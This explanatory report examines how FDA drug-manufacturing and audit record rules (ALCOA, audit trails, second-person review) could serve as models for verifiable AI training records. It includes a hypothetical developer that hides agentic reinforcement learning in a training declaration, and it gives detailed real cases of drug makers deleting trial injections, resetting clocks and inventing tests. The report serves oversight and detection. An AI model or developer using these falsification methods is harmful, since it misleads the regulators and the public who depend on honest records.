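# Data-integrity rules from drug manufacturing and financial auditing as models for AI training records

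## What is an AI training record, and why might a developer falsify one?

Data integrity means that data is complete, consistent and accurate throughout its life. For most businesses this is good practice, but the law requires drug manufacturers and companies listed on a stock exchange to keep records that are complete, made at the time of the work and traceable to a person. Those who falsify these records risk punishment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug makers' records under binding rules called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). Outside auditors examine listed companies' accounts, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for those audits and inspects the auditors.

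AI developers keep records too, mostly for their own use. A training record is the set of logs, settings, code versions, data lists and saved models that shows what happened in a training run. A training declaration is a developer's formal statement to an outside party, such as a regulator, about how it trained a model. The developer holds the record, and the declaration that the outside party reads may not match it.

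### What training leaves behind

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Developers train in stages, and each stage after the first starts from weights that an earlier stage produced. Few developers publish complete records of this process. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code, training logs and checkpoints for the models in *Olmo 3*. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with a checkpoint, settings and data mixture for each major stage.

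Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous body of text. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, including two shorter follow-on stages on selected and longer documents. The records from a run of that size include job logs, which show what each machine worked on and when it crashed. They also include configuration files (settings such as how far each step moves the weights), lists of the data, the version of the code and a long series of checkpoints.

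In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples, each pairing a request with a good response. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon took a public pretrained model through eight further stages, beginning with fine-tuning on nine million examples. That stage ran for about 13 days on 512 processors. It continued past step 7,100, but the team saw no real improvement after the early part and started the next stage from checkpoint 3,799. Because the next stage did not start from the end of this run, the order of the stages is not enough to reconstruct the model's history.

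In reinforcement learning, the model learns by writing its own answers rather than by imitating examples. A program or a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The record for this stage has to include the scoring code, the prompts, and the answers with their scores.

Agentic reinforcement learning applies the same principle to tasks in which the model takes many steps and uses tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalises the difference. Conventional reinforcement learning for language models is a decision problem with one step (T = 1), in which the model receives a prompt and gives an answer, and training maximises the expected score of that answer. The agentic version has more than one step (T > 1), and at each step the model receives only partial information about the state of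 its environment and either writes text or takes an action, such as running a search. The environment changes in response, and training maximises the total reward over the sequence, with later rewards discounted.

This kind of training produces much larger records. In the coding stage that Chang and colleagues describe, each attempt at a task ran in its own virtual machine, where the model issued tens to hundreds of commands before a set of tests returned a reward of 1 or 0. The system kept the exact tokens, the reward and the reason the attempt ended. For *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers extracted a record of each session with every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended. They audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions at a time, every one to three days, across 147 training environments.

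Developers vary in how well they keep these records. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company tracks every training run with its full lineage, so someone outside the core team could run the early post-training stages unaided. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) warns against keeping records in spreadsheets and ad hoc text logs, which make it hard to tell which configuration produced a given result. A poor record is also hard to repair. Programmers can usually regenerate the build log of ordinary software by building it again, but training does not repeat exactly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the record is "the only authoritative account" of how a checkpoint was produced.

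### The tools-only proposal

A regulator has most reason to care about that account if the law permits some kinds of AI and forbids others. One long-standing suggestion is to build AI tools rather than agents. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that tools would raise similar problems of specification and safety. The writer Gwern Branwen later raised a further difficulty in an essay titled "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs".

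Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, turned the idea into a policy programme. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to rule out that combination. According to the essay's website, this would still allow passive "oracles" that answer questions, narrow systems, general systems at human but not superhuman level, and composites of these under human oversight. Aguirre makes the case again in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools".

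Other papers suggest different limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their capabilities are limited enough. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators set enforceable limits on how much agency developers may build into their systems.

Any of these rules requires a way to tell which side of the line a model falls on. Two of Aguirre's four measures would require developers to account for the computation they use and keep it under a cap, but the amount of computation doesn't show what the model learned. Nor can anyone read that from the finished weights, which Aguirre calls an enormous set of inscrutable numbers. Testing the model's behaviour would help, but a regulator would also want to know how the developer trained it. Agentic reinforcement learning is one way to turn a tool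 into an autonomous agent. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a change from "passive responders" to proactive agents. The list of stages in a training declaration would therefore matter legally under a tools-only rule.

### One false line in a declaration

Suppose a developer has promised to build only tools. It trains an office assistant and files a training declaration with two entries, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. But part of the stage it declared as supervised fine-tuning was agentic reinforcement learning, in which the model issued commands in sandboxes (sealed-off computers) and earned rewards for finishing tasks.

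The hidden part of the training can be small. The first agent stage in the Rufus-Air recipe used about 2,000 tasks, and the team carried forward the checkpoint from step 68. Over that stage, the model's score rose from 74.0 to 83.8 on a test in which it acts as a retail customer-service agent. The reinforcement-learning stages ran on 8 to 32 machines, compared with 64 for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning alone can teach a model to use tools if the worked examples are transcripts of agents at work. Nearly 46 per cent of the fine-tuning examples that Chang and colleagues used fell into their two agent categories, and the Laguna models' fine-tuning concentrated on agentic coding. A developer could therefore produce a fairly capable agent and describe every stage truthfully, which complicates the example. A developer could also mix the two methods by letting the model attempt tasks in a sandbox, then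 fine-tuning it on the successful attempts. A regulator would have to decide in advance how to classify this.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises a related doubt. Verifiable training records might in principle show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, but that fact may not be very useful until researchers better understand how training methods affect safety. The objection is fair, and it limits what the example can establish. Checking whether a declaration is true is a narrower task than checking whether the model is safe, and it is the one that drug inspectors and auditors have experience with.

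### Error, omission and falsification

The same false line could have different causes, including honest error. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of their post-training stages several times with different settings, and an employee filling in a declaration months after such work could easily pick the wrong run. Such errors come from haste, poor tools, and careless record-keeping, since careful records take time that could go into the next model.

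A training record can be good even when something went wrong in training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a data-splitting error affected one continuation of the model's fine-tuning. The developers discarded that run, rebuilt the training sequence, and listed the discarded run in their report beside the ones they kept. Chang and colleagues likewise disclose that one point on a graph comes from a different run because the original crashed before its first evaluation finished. An examiner in drug manufacturing or auditing would find entries like these reassuring.

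Omission means leaving something out, so that what remains is true but misleading. The developer of the office assistant might describe its fine-tuning data accurately and never mention the sandboxes. Its motives could be fairly ordinary, such as protecting a trade secret, avoiding questions or saving effort. The developer also has some discretion over what counts as a "stage". The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose, awards a point for a clear and complete description of all stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) explains that the index counts each identifiable step that substantively changed the model as a stage, but allows for differences in how developers divide and name their stages.

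Some omissions are legitimate. A developer may try many training runs that contribute nothing to the released model, and these have no obvious place in a list of the model's training stages. But a developer can also claim it discarded a run when the released model was built from that run's weights. To check, an outsider would have to trace the released model back through its checkpoints.

Falsification means making or altering a record or declaration while knowing it to be false. Here the developer knows about the sandboxes and writes "supervised fine-tuning" anyway. If it expects nobody to look further, one false entry is enough. If it expects a regulator to compare the declaration with the training record, it must also remove the reward settings, relabel the jobs, supply a data list for fine-tuning that never took place, and make all of those files agree with one another.

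A developer could have several reasons to falsify a training record. Aguirre's programme would impose strict liability for harm on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would offer safe harbours from that liability to encourage more limited systems. A dishonest developer would therefore have a reason to make its system look more limited than it is. Competition adds to the pressure. Aguirre describes a race in which no participant feels able to stop alone, for fear that the others will rush ahead. Individual employees may have smaller reasons. For example, an engineer who discovers a mistake after the declaration has been submitted might prefer to change a log than admit it. These incentives do not show that any developer has falsified a training record.

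In practice, an honest error becomes an omission once somebody notices it and doesn't report it, and becomes falsification once somebody edits the log to match the error. Knowledge and intent separate these categories, but an outsider can rarely observe either directly.

### Who writes the records

The proposal that AI developers should keep records for outsiders to check dates back at least to 2020. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that without a way to verify developers' claims, people who use AI systems or are affected by them are exposed to "potentially ambiguous, misleading, or false claims". They also expected verification to reduce the pressure to cut corners for a competitive edge. They recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit trails for safety-critical AI, by which they meant traceable logs of the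 steps in a system's operation and perhaps in its design and testing. In drug regulation, the term refers more narrowly to a secure, time-stamped, computer-generated log of who created, changed or deleted a record. Brundage and colleagues noted that developers could already produce much of the material, including code changes and logs of training runs, but that AI lacked a standard for what to keep, of the kind that the nuclear industry and others had.

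Avin, Belfield and colleagues followed this up in *Science* with *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021). They argued that outside audits depend on developers documenting their work, that other fields have clear standards for retaining such information, and that auditors need strong incentives to report their findings accurately. Progress since then has been slow on auditable training records. *SciCheck* (2026) finds that most integrity tools for machine learning check the data and not the training process, and that none of them produces a record that an independent party can audit. Liu and Sharma observe in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that every scientific claim in the field depends at first on trusting whoever trained the model.

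Drug manufacturing and financial auditing are useful comparisons because both start from that same position. A drug company's own analysts record the test results that decide whether a batch can be sold, and a listed company's own staff keep the ledger behind its accounts. Both companies know far more than their examiners and may gain from a false entry. Regulators and auditors have worked on this problem for decades. The FDA defines a sound record by the acronym ALCOA (attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate), and auditors use sampling to draw conclusions about a whole set of records from part of it. Both fields also have a history of frauds, some caught early and some very late, against which to judge how well the rules work. They have one advantage that an examiner of AI training may lack. An inspector can send a retained tablet to another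 laboratory and an auditor can write to a company's bank, but nobody can repeat a whole training run and count on getting the same weights.

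## What do drug-manufacturing rules require of a record?

The binding American rules on drug records are in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR), mostly in part 211, which covers finished medicines. Many of its sections date from September 1978, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, and were written with paper records in mind. Laboratories have since moved much of their work onto computers, and FDA inspectors have found more and more data-integrity violations. The FDA responded with *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), which has 18 questions and answers on how the older rules apply to modern systems.

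The FDA's definition of data integrity requires data to be complete, consistent and accurate, and a number without context doesn't meet it. For example, the FDA notes that "23" is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. A reader may also need to know who obtained the number, when, on which instrument and from which material. The FDA calls this context metadata, and a company should keep it with the number for as long as it keeps the record.

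### The five ALCOA attributes

The acronym ALCOA comes from guidance, but the FDA ties each of its five attributes to binding regulations.

A record is attributable if it identifies the person who did the work. Section 211.188 requires this for the significant steps in making a batch, and section 211.194 requires it for laboratory tests and their review by a second person. Under section 211.101, one employee adds an ingredient and another verifies it, unless automated equipment adds it. Without names, an investigator who finds a bad entry doesn't know whom to question, and a company can more easily record a step that nobody performed without being contradicted.

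The FDA ties the requirement that records be legible to section 211.180. *Data Integrity* (Sklamberg, 2018), a lawyer's presentation on the FDA's approach, sums up legibility as "no overwriting", meaning that a correction must not hide the entry it replaces. An electronic file is also illegible if nobody still has the software to open it.

Section 211.100(b) requires employees to document production steps "at the time of performance" and to record and justify any departure from the written procedure. Section 211.160 sets the same requirements for laboratory controls. The timing requirement stops people from writing up their work after they know how it turned out. For the same reason, the FDA does not let an analyst write results on loose paper, copy them into a notebook later, and throw the paper away.

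The record must also be the original or a true copy, under sections 211.180 and 211.194. Under section 211.68(b), backups must be exact, complete and secure from alteration or loss. A temporary copy kept only in case the computer crashes does not count as a backup. These rules guard against tidied-up copies, which may differ from the original in ways that later readers cannot see.

To keep records accurate, section 211.68 requires companies to check the inputs and outputs of their computer systems. Section 211.22 makes the quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, responsible for reviewing production records. The FDA expects companies to test each use of a system as well as the system itself, because software that works properly can still hold a batch record with a wrong formula.

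Accuracy is the hardest of the five attributes to judge by reading the record. An analyst can enter a false number legibly, on time and with a genuine signature. Many of the FDA's more detailed controls therefore aim only to make it hard to make a false entry without leaving traces elsewhere.

Regulators and industry later lengthened the acronym. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available, and ALCOA++ adds traceable. All ten attributes appear in a July 2025 draft of European documentation rules, *Chapter 4* from PIC/S (the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an arrangement among medicines regulators). A complete record contains everything critical to recreating an event. Consistent records follow one system for dates, units and rounding. Enduring records last for the whole retention period, and reviewers and inspectors can access available records throughout it. A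 reader can follow a traceable record's history and any changes to it. The draft's glossary treats the additions as implicit in the original five. That seems right for the American rules too, since the FDA's definition begins with completeness and consistency.

### Part 11 and the audit trail

Part 11 of the same title covers electronic records and signatures. The FDA says it applies to certain records that other FDA regulations require. Part 211 determines which manufacturing records a company must keep, and part 11 sets conditions for keeping and signing them electronically.

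Section 211.186 requires a "full signature, handwritten" on the master production record, which sets out how to make a product. Under part 11, the FDA accepts an electronic signature instead if the company's controls link the signature securely to the record. The company should also document how it identifies the person who signed. The FDA was still re-examining part 11 when it published its 2018 guidance, which referred companies to a separate document on the part's scope.

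Electronic systems need an audit trail because a computer can replace one value with another without leaving a visible trace, whereas a correction on paper usually leaves a crossed-out line. For a chromatography run, the FDA expects the trail to show the user's name, the date and time, the settings used to measure the result and the details of any reprocessing. An audit trail may also log actions on the system itself, such as an attempt to rename or delete a file.

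### Testing one batch

High-performance liquid chromatography can measure how much active ingredient a tablet contains. A pump pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column, the components emerge at different times, and a detector plots each one as a peak. The area under the peak gives the amount. The software measures that area by drawing a baseline beneath the peak, and an analyst can move the baseline afterwards. The FDA points out that this can make a peak appear smaller or larger. The reported result can therefore change without the tablet being retested.

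Suppose a batch must contain between 95 and 105 per cent of the amount on the label. Section 211.194(a), which FindLaw reproduces, requires the laboratory to record where the sample came from, its quantity and lot number, the dates on which staff took and received it, and the test method.

The analyst logs in under a personal account and runs a system suitability test, which involves injecting a standard solution several times to check that the instrument's readings agree. If the laboratory uses a real drug sample for this test, the FDA says the sample should come from a different batch and have properties the laboratory already knows well. Otherwise an analyst could run the batch as an instrument check, look at the result, and start the official test only if the batch was going to pass.

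During the official test, the system should save each injection to durable storage as soon as it finishes. If the analyst stops an injection halfway, the audit trail should record the interruption, and the laboratory should investigate and justify it. The analyst might have had an innocent reason, such as a leaking pump, or might have seen a bad peak forming on the screen.

The software now reports 93 per cent, which is below the limit. If the analyst suspects that the baseline is in the wrong place, the laboratory must follow a written procedure for reprocessing and keep every result, and it should explain the change in its documents. The FDA adds that most analyses should not regularly need reprocessing, so a laboratory that does it every week can expect questions.

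If the result is still 93 per cent, the company cannot keep testing tablets until one passes. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. Each extra test gives a substandard batch another chance to pass. If the batch has a one-in-five chance of passing any single test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A record that contained only the passing result would be accurate but badly misleading.

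Section 211.192 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) instead requires the company to investigate the failure thoroughly, even if the batch has already left the factory. The investigation must cover other batches that may share the problem, and the company must record its conclusions and what it did next.

The investigators might discover that the analyst had diluted the sample incorrectly, which could be a sound scientific reason to invalidate the result. The 93 per cent result would stay in the batch record, with the report that explains why it doesn't count. Without a sound scientific reason to invalidate the result, the company has to include it when deciding whether the batch meets its specification.

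A second person reviews the laboratory record for accuracy, completeness and compliance with the relevant standards. The quality unit then receives the full batch record, including any invalidated data, before it decides whether to release the batch.

### Forms, logins and printouts

An analyst who disliked a result could get around these steps by filling out a fresh form with a better one, so the FDA wants companies to control blank forms. The quality unit may issue them in numbered sets and should reconcile each set afterwards. If it hands out forms 1 to 40, it should be able to account for all 40, including any that the analyst spoiled. Each spoiled form stays in the permanent record with a written reason for its replacement. Bound notebooks with numbered pages serve the same purpose, since a missing page leaves a gap in the numbering. Sklamberg cites a case in which a supervisor photocopied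 a blank investigation form because the original contained mistakes.

Section 211.125, in eCFR, requires a drug company to reconcile the labels it issued with those it used and returned, and to investigate any discrepancy outside narrow limits. The company can skip this reconciliation for some kinds of label if it examines every one. Section 211.103 requires the company to compare the actual yield of each phase of production with the theoretical yield, and a second person must verify the calculation. These checks tie the records to physical materials, so a company that hid part of a batch would also have to explain what had happened to the ingredients and labels.

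A computer system's administrator can alter files and settings, and so often has more power over a record than the analyst does. The FDA recommends giving this role to someone independent of the people responsible for the record's content. In one case, described in a warning letter that Sklamberg quotes, analysts with administrator passwords had changed a chromatography computer's clock, which changed the apparent order of their tests. Even a complete audit trail would be misleading if its times were wrong.

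When people share a login, the audit trail shows an account that any of them could have used, and the FDA regards such a system as a breach of the regulations. It accepts shared accounts only if they let users view data without being able to change anything. Even these are unsuitable for a second-person review, because the company must be able to identify the reviewer too.

Someone also has to review the audit trail. The FDA says reviewers should check changes to the data when they review the rest of the record, much as they would check cross-outs on paper. Where the regulations set a time for reviewing data, such as after each significant manufacturing step or before release, the same timing applies to the audit trail. Otherwise, the company decides how often to review it, based on risk.

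The FDA accepts that a printout from a balance or a pH meter may be the original record, but a printout can't replace an electronic file that a later reader could reprocess. The FDA's example is infrared spectroscopy, which identifies substances by the light they absorb. A printed spectrum shows one fixed view of the data, and it may leave out a contaminant if it doesn't show the full range.

If a colleague reports a false record that none of these controls revealed, the company must not handle the report informally. The FDA requires a full investigation of any known or suspected falsification, regardless of who reported it or how. The investigation must establish the cause and the effect on patients, the product and the reliability of other data.

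### The adulteration rule and the right to inspect

These rules get their legal force from the definition of an adulterated drug. Under section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls behind it do not conform to CGMP. Record-keeping is part of CGMP, so a company with incomplete test records can be selling adulterated drugs even if no laboratory could find anything wrong with them.

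This strictness follows from how companies test medicines. A chromatography test destroys the tablet, so the laboratory tests a few and relies on evidence, much of it in the records, that the factory made the rest in the same way. If the records are unreliable, the company no longer has good reason to believe that the untested tablets are sound, although they may well be. However, the FDA does not treat every lapse alike. Sklamberg doubts that it has a simple "zero tolerance" policy and says its response depends partly on how severe the problem is.

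Inspectors can examine a company's records directly and do not have to rely on its summary of them. Section 704(a) of the Act extends an inspection to "all things therein" that bear on whether a drug is adulterated, including files, papers and processes. Section 211.180(c) requires the company to let authorised inspectors see and copy its records, and the FDA applies this to electronic data too. An email that authorises the release of a batch is a CGMP record. The agency also routinely asks for documents that the company kept for other reasons, such as shipping records, if they help to reconstruct what happened. An employee who falsifies a batch record might not think to change these other documents, or might not have access to them.

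The Act and the regulations are binding, but the 2018 guidance is not. A company may use a different approach if it satisfies the law, and the FDA explains that "should" in the guidance marks a recommendation. The law therefore requires original records, complete test data and second-person review, while the numbered forms and the independent administrator are only recommended. The distinction isn't always so clear in practice. The guidance says only that an audit trail "should" capture aborted injections, but a laboratory that lost those records would struggle to show that it had met the legal requirement for complete data.

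### British, PIC/S and EU rules

Other regulators worked on the same problem at about the same time. ECA Academy's *Data Integrity* lists four texts from 2016: the FDA's first draft in April, a third draft from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in July, and a PIC/S draft and 23 answers from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in August. The British draft's title includes "GxP", a general term for good practice in fields such as manufacturing, laboratory work and clinical trials, so it has a broader scope than the FDA's guidance.

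PIC/S, an informal body, adopted the final version of its data-integrity guidance in June 2021. The guidance does not bind manufacturers. According to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *PIC/S Finalizes New Guidance on Data Management and Integrity*, it is primarily for inspectors, although manufacturers can use it to learn what regulators expect. The FDA wrote its own guidance for industry.

The European Union combines binding law with a detailed guide to good manufacturing practice. Chapter 4 of the guide covers documentation, and Annex 11 covers computerised systems. The European Commission describes the current version of *Chapter 4* (2011) as guidance for interpreting the legal principles.

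The 2025 draft of Chapter 4 addresses many of the same topics as the FDA's guidance. Under the PIC/S text, anyone who alters an entry should sign and date the change and leave the original readable. Companies should keep logbooks that show, in date order, who used each major piece of equipment. They must keep batch documents for one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is longer. The draft also makes the manufacturer accountable for records that AI or other automatic tools produce. The accompanying draft of Annex 11 strengthens controls on audit trails, electronic signatures, security, backup and archiving, according to PharmTech (2025).

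Neither revision had taken effect by early December 2026, and the existing versions of Chapter 4 and Annex 11 remain in use until the European Commission replaces them. The EMA's inspectors and PIC/S drafted both revisions together, and the public consultation closed on 7 October 2025. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from a conference in April that the drafting group had finished reviewing comments on Chapter 4. For Annex 11, the group had sorted about 2,900 comments but had not yet reviewed them in detail. The EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending both final texts to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Annex 22, which covers artificial intelligence and belongs to the same package, was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks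 Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

The law behind the guide is also changing. The EU's new pharmaceutical legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), and becomes applicable in 2028, according to Neary's *General Regulatory Update* (2026), a presentation from the Irish medicines regulator. It will repeal Directive 2001/83/EC, the legal basis for Chapter 4 as it applies to human medicines, so even a newly revised chapter will soon need a new legal basis.

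## How have drug makers falsified records, and how were they caught?

Most of the public evidence about false drug records comes from the FDA's warning letters. After an inspection, investigators can give the company a list of problems, called a Form 483, and the company replies. If the reply doesn't satisfy the FDA, the agency may send a warning letter, which it publishes after blacking out trade details such as product names. These letters contain the agency's findings, not a court's, and some of the conduct they describe could have an innocent explanation. The evidence against Ranbaxy is stronger because the company pleaded guilty.

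### Trial tests before the official one

The FDA's ban on "testing into compliance" works only if every test leaves a record. A laboratory can get around it by testing a batch unofficially first and deleting any result that fails. Laboratories call these unofficial tests "trial injections".

FDA investigators found this practice in November 2013 at a Sun Pharmaceutical plant in Gujarat, India. According to the warning letter, reproduced in BioSpace's *FDA Slams Sun Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd For Continued Violations At Plant* (2014), a search of one laboratory computer revealed 5,301 deleted chromatograms, the plots that show each test's peaks. Many came from trial injections of batches.

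In one case, on 26 August 2011, an employee ran trial tests on samples for a stability study, which checks whether a drug keeps its quality in storage, and then deleted the raw files. The next day, the laboratory tested the same batch for unknown impurities and reported a result within the limit. The trial results had exceeded that limit several times. Staff had named the trial samples using the last three digits of the batch numbers, presumably to tell the batches apart. Investigators used those names to match the deleted tests to the official ones, and a senior quality-control officer confirmed that the samples came from real batches.

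The plant's gas chromatography software made deletion even easier to hide, because it kept no audit trail of deletions and reused a deleted file's sequence number for the next test. A folder with several tests missing could therefore look complete. Investigators still found deleted files that had the same names as official ones but different times and data. At their request, staff calculated the results from one deleted set, and the material failed its impurity limit, although the official result from the day before was a pass. Sun's own review later found 47 apparent trial injections with failing results, and some of the batches involved had gone to the American market.

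The FDA rarely says how often a laboratory left test results out of its official records, but it did for an Apotex plant in India. For one test on one product, the laboratory had left 2,803 of 44,643 injection results (6.3 per cent) out of its official data folder, according to Unger Consulting's collection of FDA warning letters, *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2016). Some of these may not have been failures, since an analyst might also discard a run because of a faulty instrument.

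Some laboratories hid their trial tests better than others. At Micro Labs, also in India, analysts named some samples "TEST" and saved the data in a folder called "Trial". Managers told investigators that the practice had ended in February 2014, but an audit trail showed another trial injection that March. At Wockhardt, analysts appear to have labelled trial samples as standard solutions. RAPS's *In Second Warning Letter to Wockhardt, FDA Alleges* reports that the company deleted all its trial data after the FDA found problems at another of its plants.

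Trial injections were still in use in October 2025, when investigators inspected a plant in Illinois where the written procedure was to run a trial injection and leave it out of the raw data. According to the FDA's follow-up letter, *Ava Inc* (2026), the company explained that the injections checked whether the instrument was ready. That is a legitimate purpose, but the analysts had used samples of real products. In one case they disregarded trial results outside the specification and reported a later result that passed. Investigators found the trial chromatograms on the laboratory's system and some other deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin.

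### Deleted data and reset clocks

Analysts can also run the official test and change the result afterwards. In 2014, the FDA inspected three plants belonging to Ipca Laboratories, another Indian manufacturer. Analysts at the Ratlam plant had administrator access to the laboratory's computers and, according to the FDA's *Ipca Laboratories Limited* (2016), used it to delete results, alter how peaks were measured and change the computers' clocks.

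In one test, the laboratory reported a passing result dated 12 June 2013. Investigators found that somebody had apparently set the clock back to that date on or after 18 June and reprocessed the data until it passed. They also noticed that the laboratory had measured the peaks in the sample and in the reference standard with different settings, without giving a reason. When the investigators had the peaks measured again with appropriate settings, the result was outside the limits. An analyst told them that after a failure "we set back the date/time setting and re-integrate", which means redrawing the baselines under the peaks. Staff did this for raw materials, partly finished products and finished ingredients.

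The audit trails at Ratlam recorded some tests whose results no longer existed. On 4 June 2013, for example, an analyst stopped an injection partway through and injected the sample again, and the system automatically deleted the first result. The laboratory reported the second result, which passed. The audit trail still showed that there had been an earlier test, though it could not show what the result would have been.

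On 5 August 2013, Ipca's quality managers received an anonymous email saying "Falsification is going on" and asking them to act. The company spent nearly four months investigating audit trails from two of its gas chromatography instruments. It found bad practices but concluded that none was critical. The FDA investigator read the same records during a five-day inspection and found altered clocks, manipulated peaks and overwritten files, which a quality manager then agreed were critical by the company's own standards. The company's reviewers had either missed this evidence or chosen not to report it.

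At Ipca's two other plants, the quality units reviewed only printouts, so they could not detect files that analysts had overwritten or never printed.

### A second set of records

A factory that reports false figures may still need the true ones to run its production. The FDA inspected Marck Biosciences' plant in Kheda, India, in late 2013 and found that the company kept unofficial records of its visual inspections, in which workers look for defects. *FDA Finds Falsified Data, Serious Mold and Decaying Frogs at Pharmaceutical Company* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that the official record for one batch listed 18 failed units, while the actual number was 200. Investigators discovered the false counts by comparing the two sets of records. The company couldn't prove that it had removed all the defective units. Employees had also written important manufacturing data on scratch paper, and these figures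 did not always match the official ones.

Other companies threw the first version away. At the Sun plant, investigators found about ten waste bags of torn or partly destroyed records. Six of the torn papers were forms for extending the deadline on a corrective action, and investigators could find official copies of only three. Another torn record was for the calibration of a balance. An employee said he had used the wrong weights, repeated the calibration and discarded the original record. He was probably trying to tidy up a mistake, but anyone who read the official file would have believed the calibration went right the first time.

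A more recent case involved Tentamus India, a laboratory in Hyderabad that tests drugs for other companies. When an FDA inspection began there in August 2025, the investigator saw staff trying to remove two large garbage bags. According to the FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), the bags contained torn test results and spreadsheets with handwritten notes. For one study, the official file held only handwritten values, and the original data was in the bags. Staff had also recorded results and method changes in personal diaries. The company replied that the discarded study was unrelated to drugs for the United States. The FDA did not accept this because the laboratory used the same equipment and procedures for all its customers.

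The investigator also found eight internal audit forms in a stack of papers in a manager's office. The company had denied using such forms. On one form, company staff had noted that some microbiology samples were missing from an incubator, although a logbook entry recorded them being put there. The manager said that senior management had told him not to share details of the audits with the FDA.

### Tests that nobody ran

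Inspectors can check for invented tests, which leave no deleted file to recover, by looking for the physical objects that many tests involve. A microbiology laboratory places samples on plates of nutrient, keeps them warm in an incubator and counts the colonies of microbes that grow. At Ipca's Ratlam plant, the records for one group listed 45 samples in progress, but investigators couldn't find three of the plates. Managers then reported that they had found one of the three. Its handwriting differed from the handwriting on all the other plates, and a microbiologist admitted making it to fill the gap.

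For another set of tests, the laboratory had paperwork for 117 samples, but the incubators contained 74. Ipca later explained that it had been moving the laboratory to another floor at the time. The FDA noted that nobody had mentioned a move during the inspection.

The same investigators caught an analyst filling in a record late. On 14 July 2014, one of them saw that a refrigerator's temperature log stopped at 9 July. When the investigator asked for the log later that day, it had entries up to 13 July. The analyst said three times that she had written down each temperature on the date shown. Her supervisor later admitted telling her to fill in the entries afterwards.

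Investigators saw a similar change in December 2025 at Wizcure Pharmaa, an Indian maker of sterile medicines. According to the FDA's (2026) warning letter of 24 June, they saw microbial growth on plates from routine checks, but the next day plates with the same identification were clean. Managers and a microbiologist confirmed that staff had thrown out the originals and replaced them. When the investigators tracked new plates closely, several showed contamination in the area where the company filled sterile products, so the false records had concealed a risk to patients.

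Sometimes the main published evidence is an admission. Marck's head of production told an investigator that he filled in the quality checks in the batch record without doing them. The FDA's *Laboratorios Jaloma S.A. de C.V* (2026), a letter to a Mexican manufacturer, reports that a microbiologist admitted under questioning that recorded samples had never been taken. *Data Integrity Violations at an OTC Manufacturer* describes a factory in Thailand whose laboratory manager said staff had fabricated tests to prepare for the FDA's inspection.

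Missing data is harder to interpret. At the Illinois plant, a daily log listed drug tests on an infrared instrument between 23 and 30 September 2025, but the instrument's audit trail was blank for those days. The tests may not have taken place, or the system may have lost the data, since an analyst said it often crashed. The FDA cited the plant for incomplete records but did not accuse it of inventing the tests.

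### Ranbaxy

In the largest of these cases, an employee of Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs (copies of brand-name medicines), took the evidence to the government. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) recounts that Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy executive, met with his boss, Rajinder Kumar, on 18 August 2004. Kumar handed him a World Health Organization report, according to *Capping a scandal* (The Week, 2019). An inspector had visited Vimta Labs, a contractor that ran clinical tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS medicine. Many of the patients did not seem to exist, and much of the data from their blood appeared to be invented.

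Thakur began to check whether Ranbaxy's own records had the same problem. According to ThePrint, he assigned each member of his team a region of the world and told them to compare the company's raw manufacturing data with its submissions to regulators there. Nobody had done this before. Different groups handled different regions and almost never shared information with each other.

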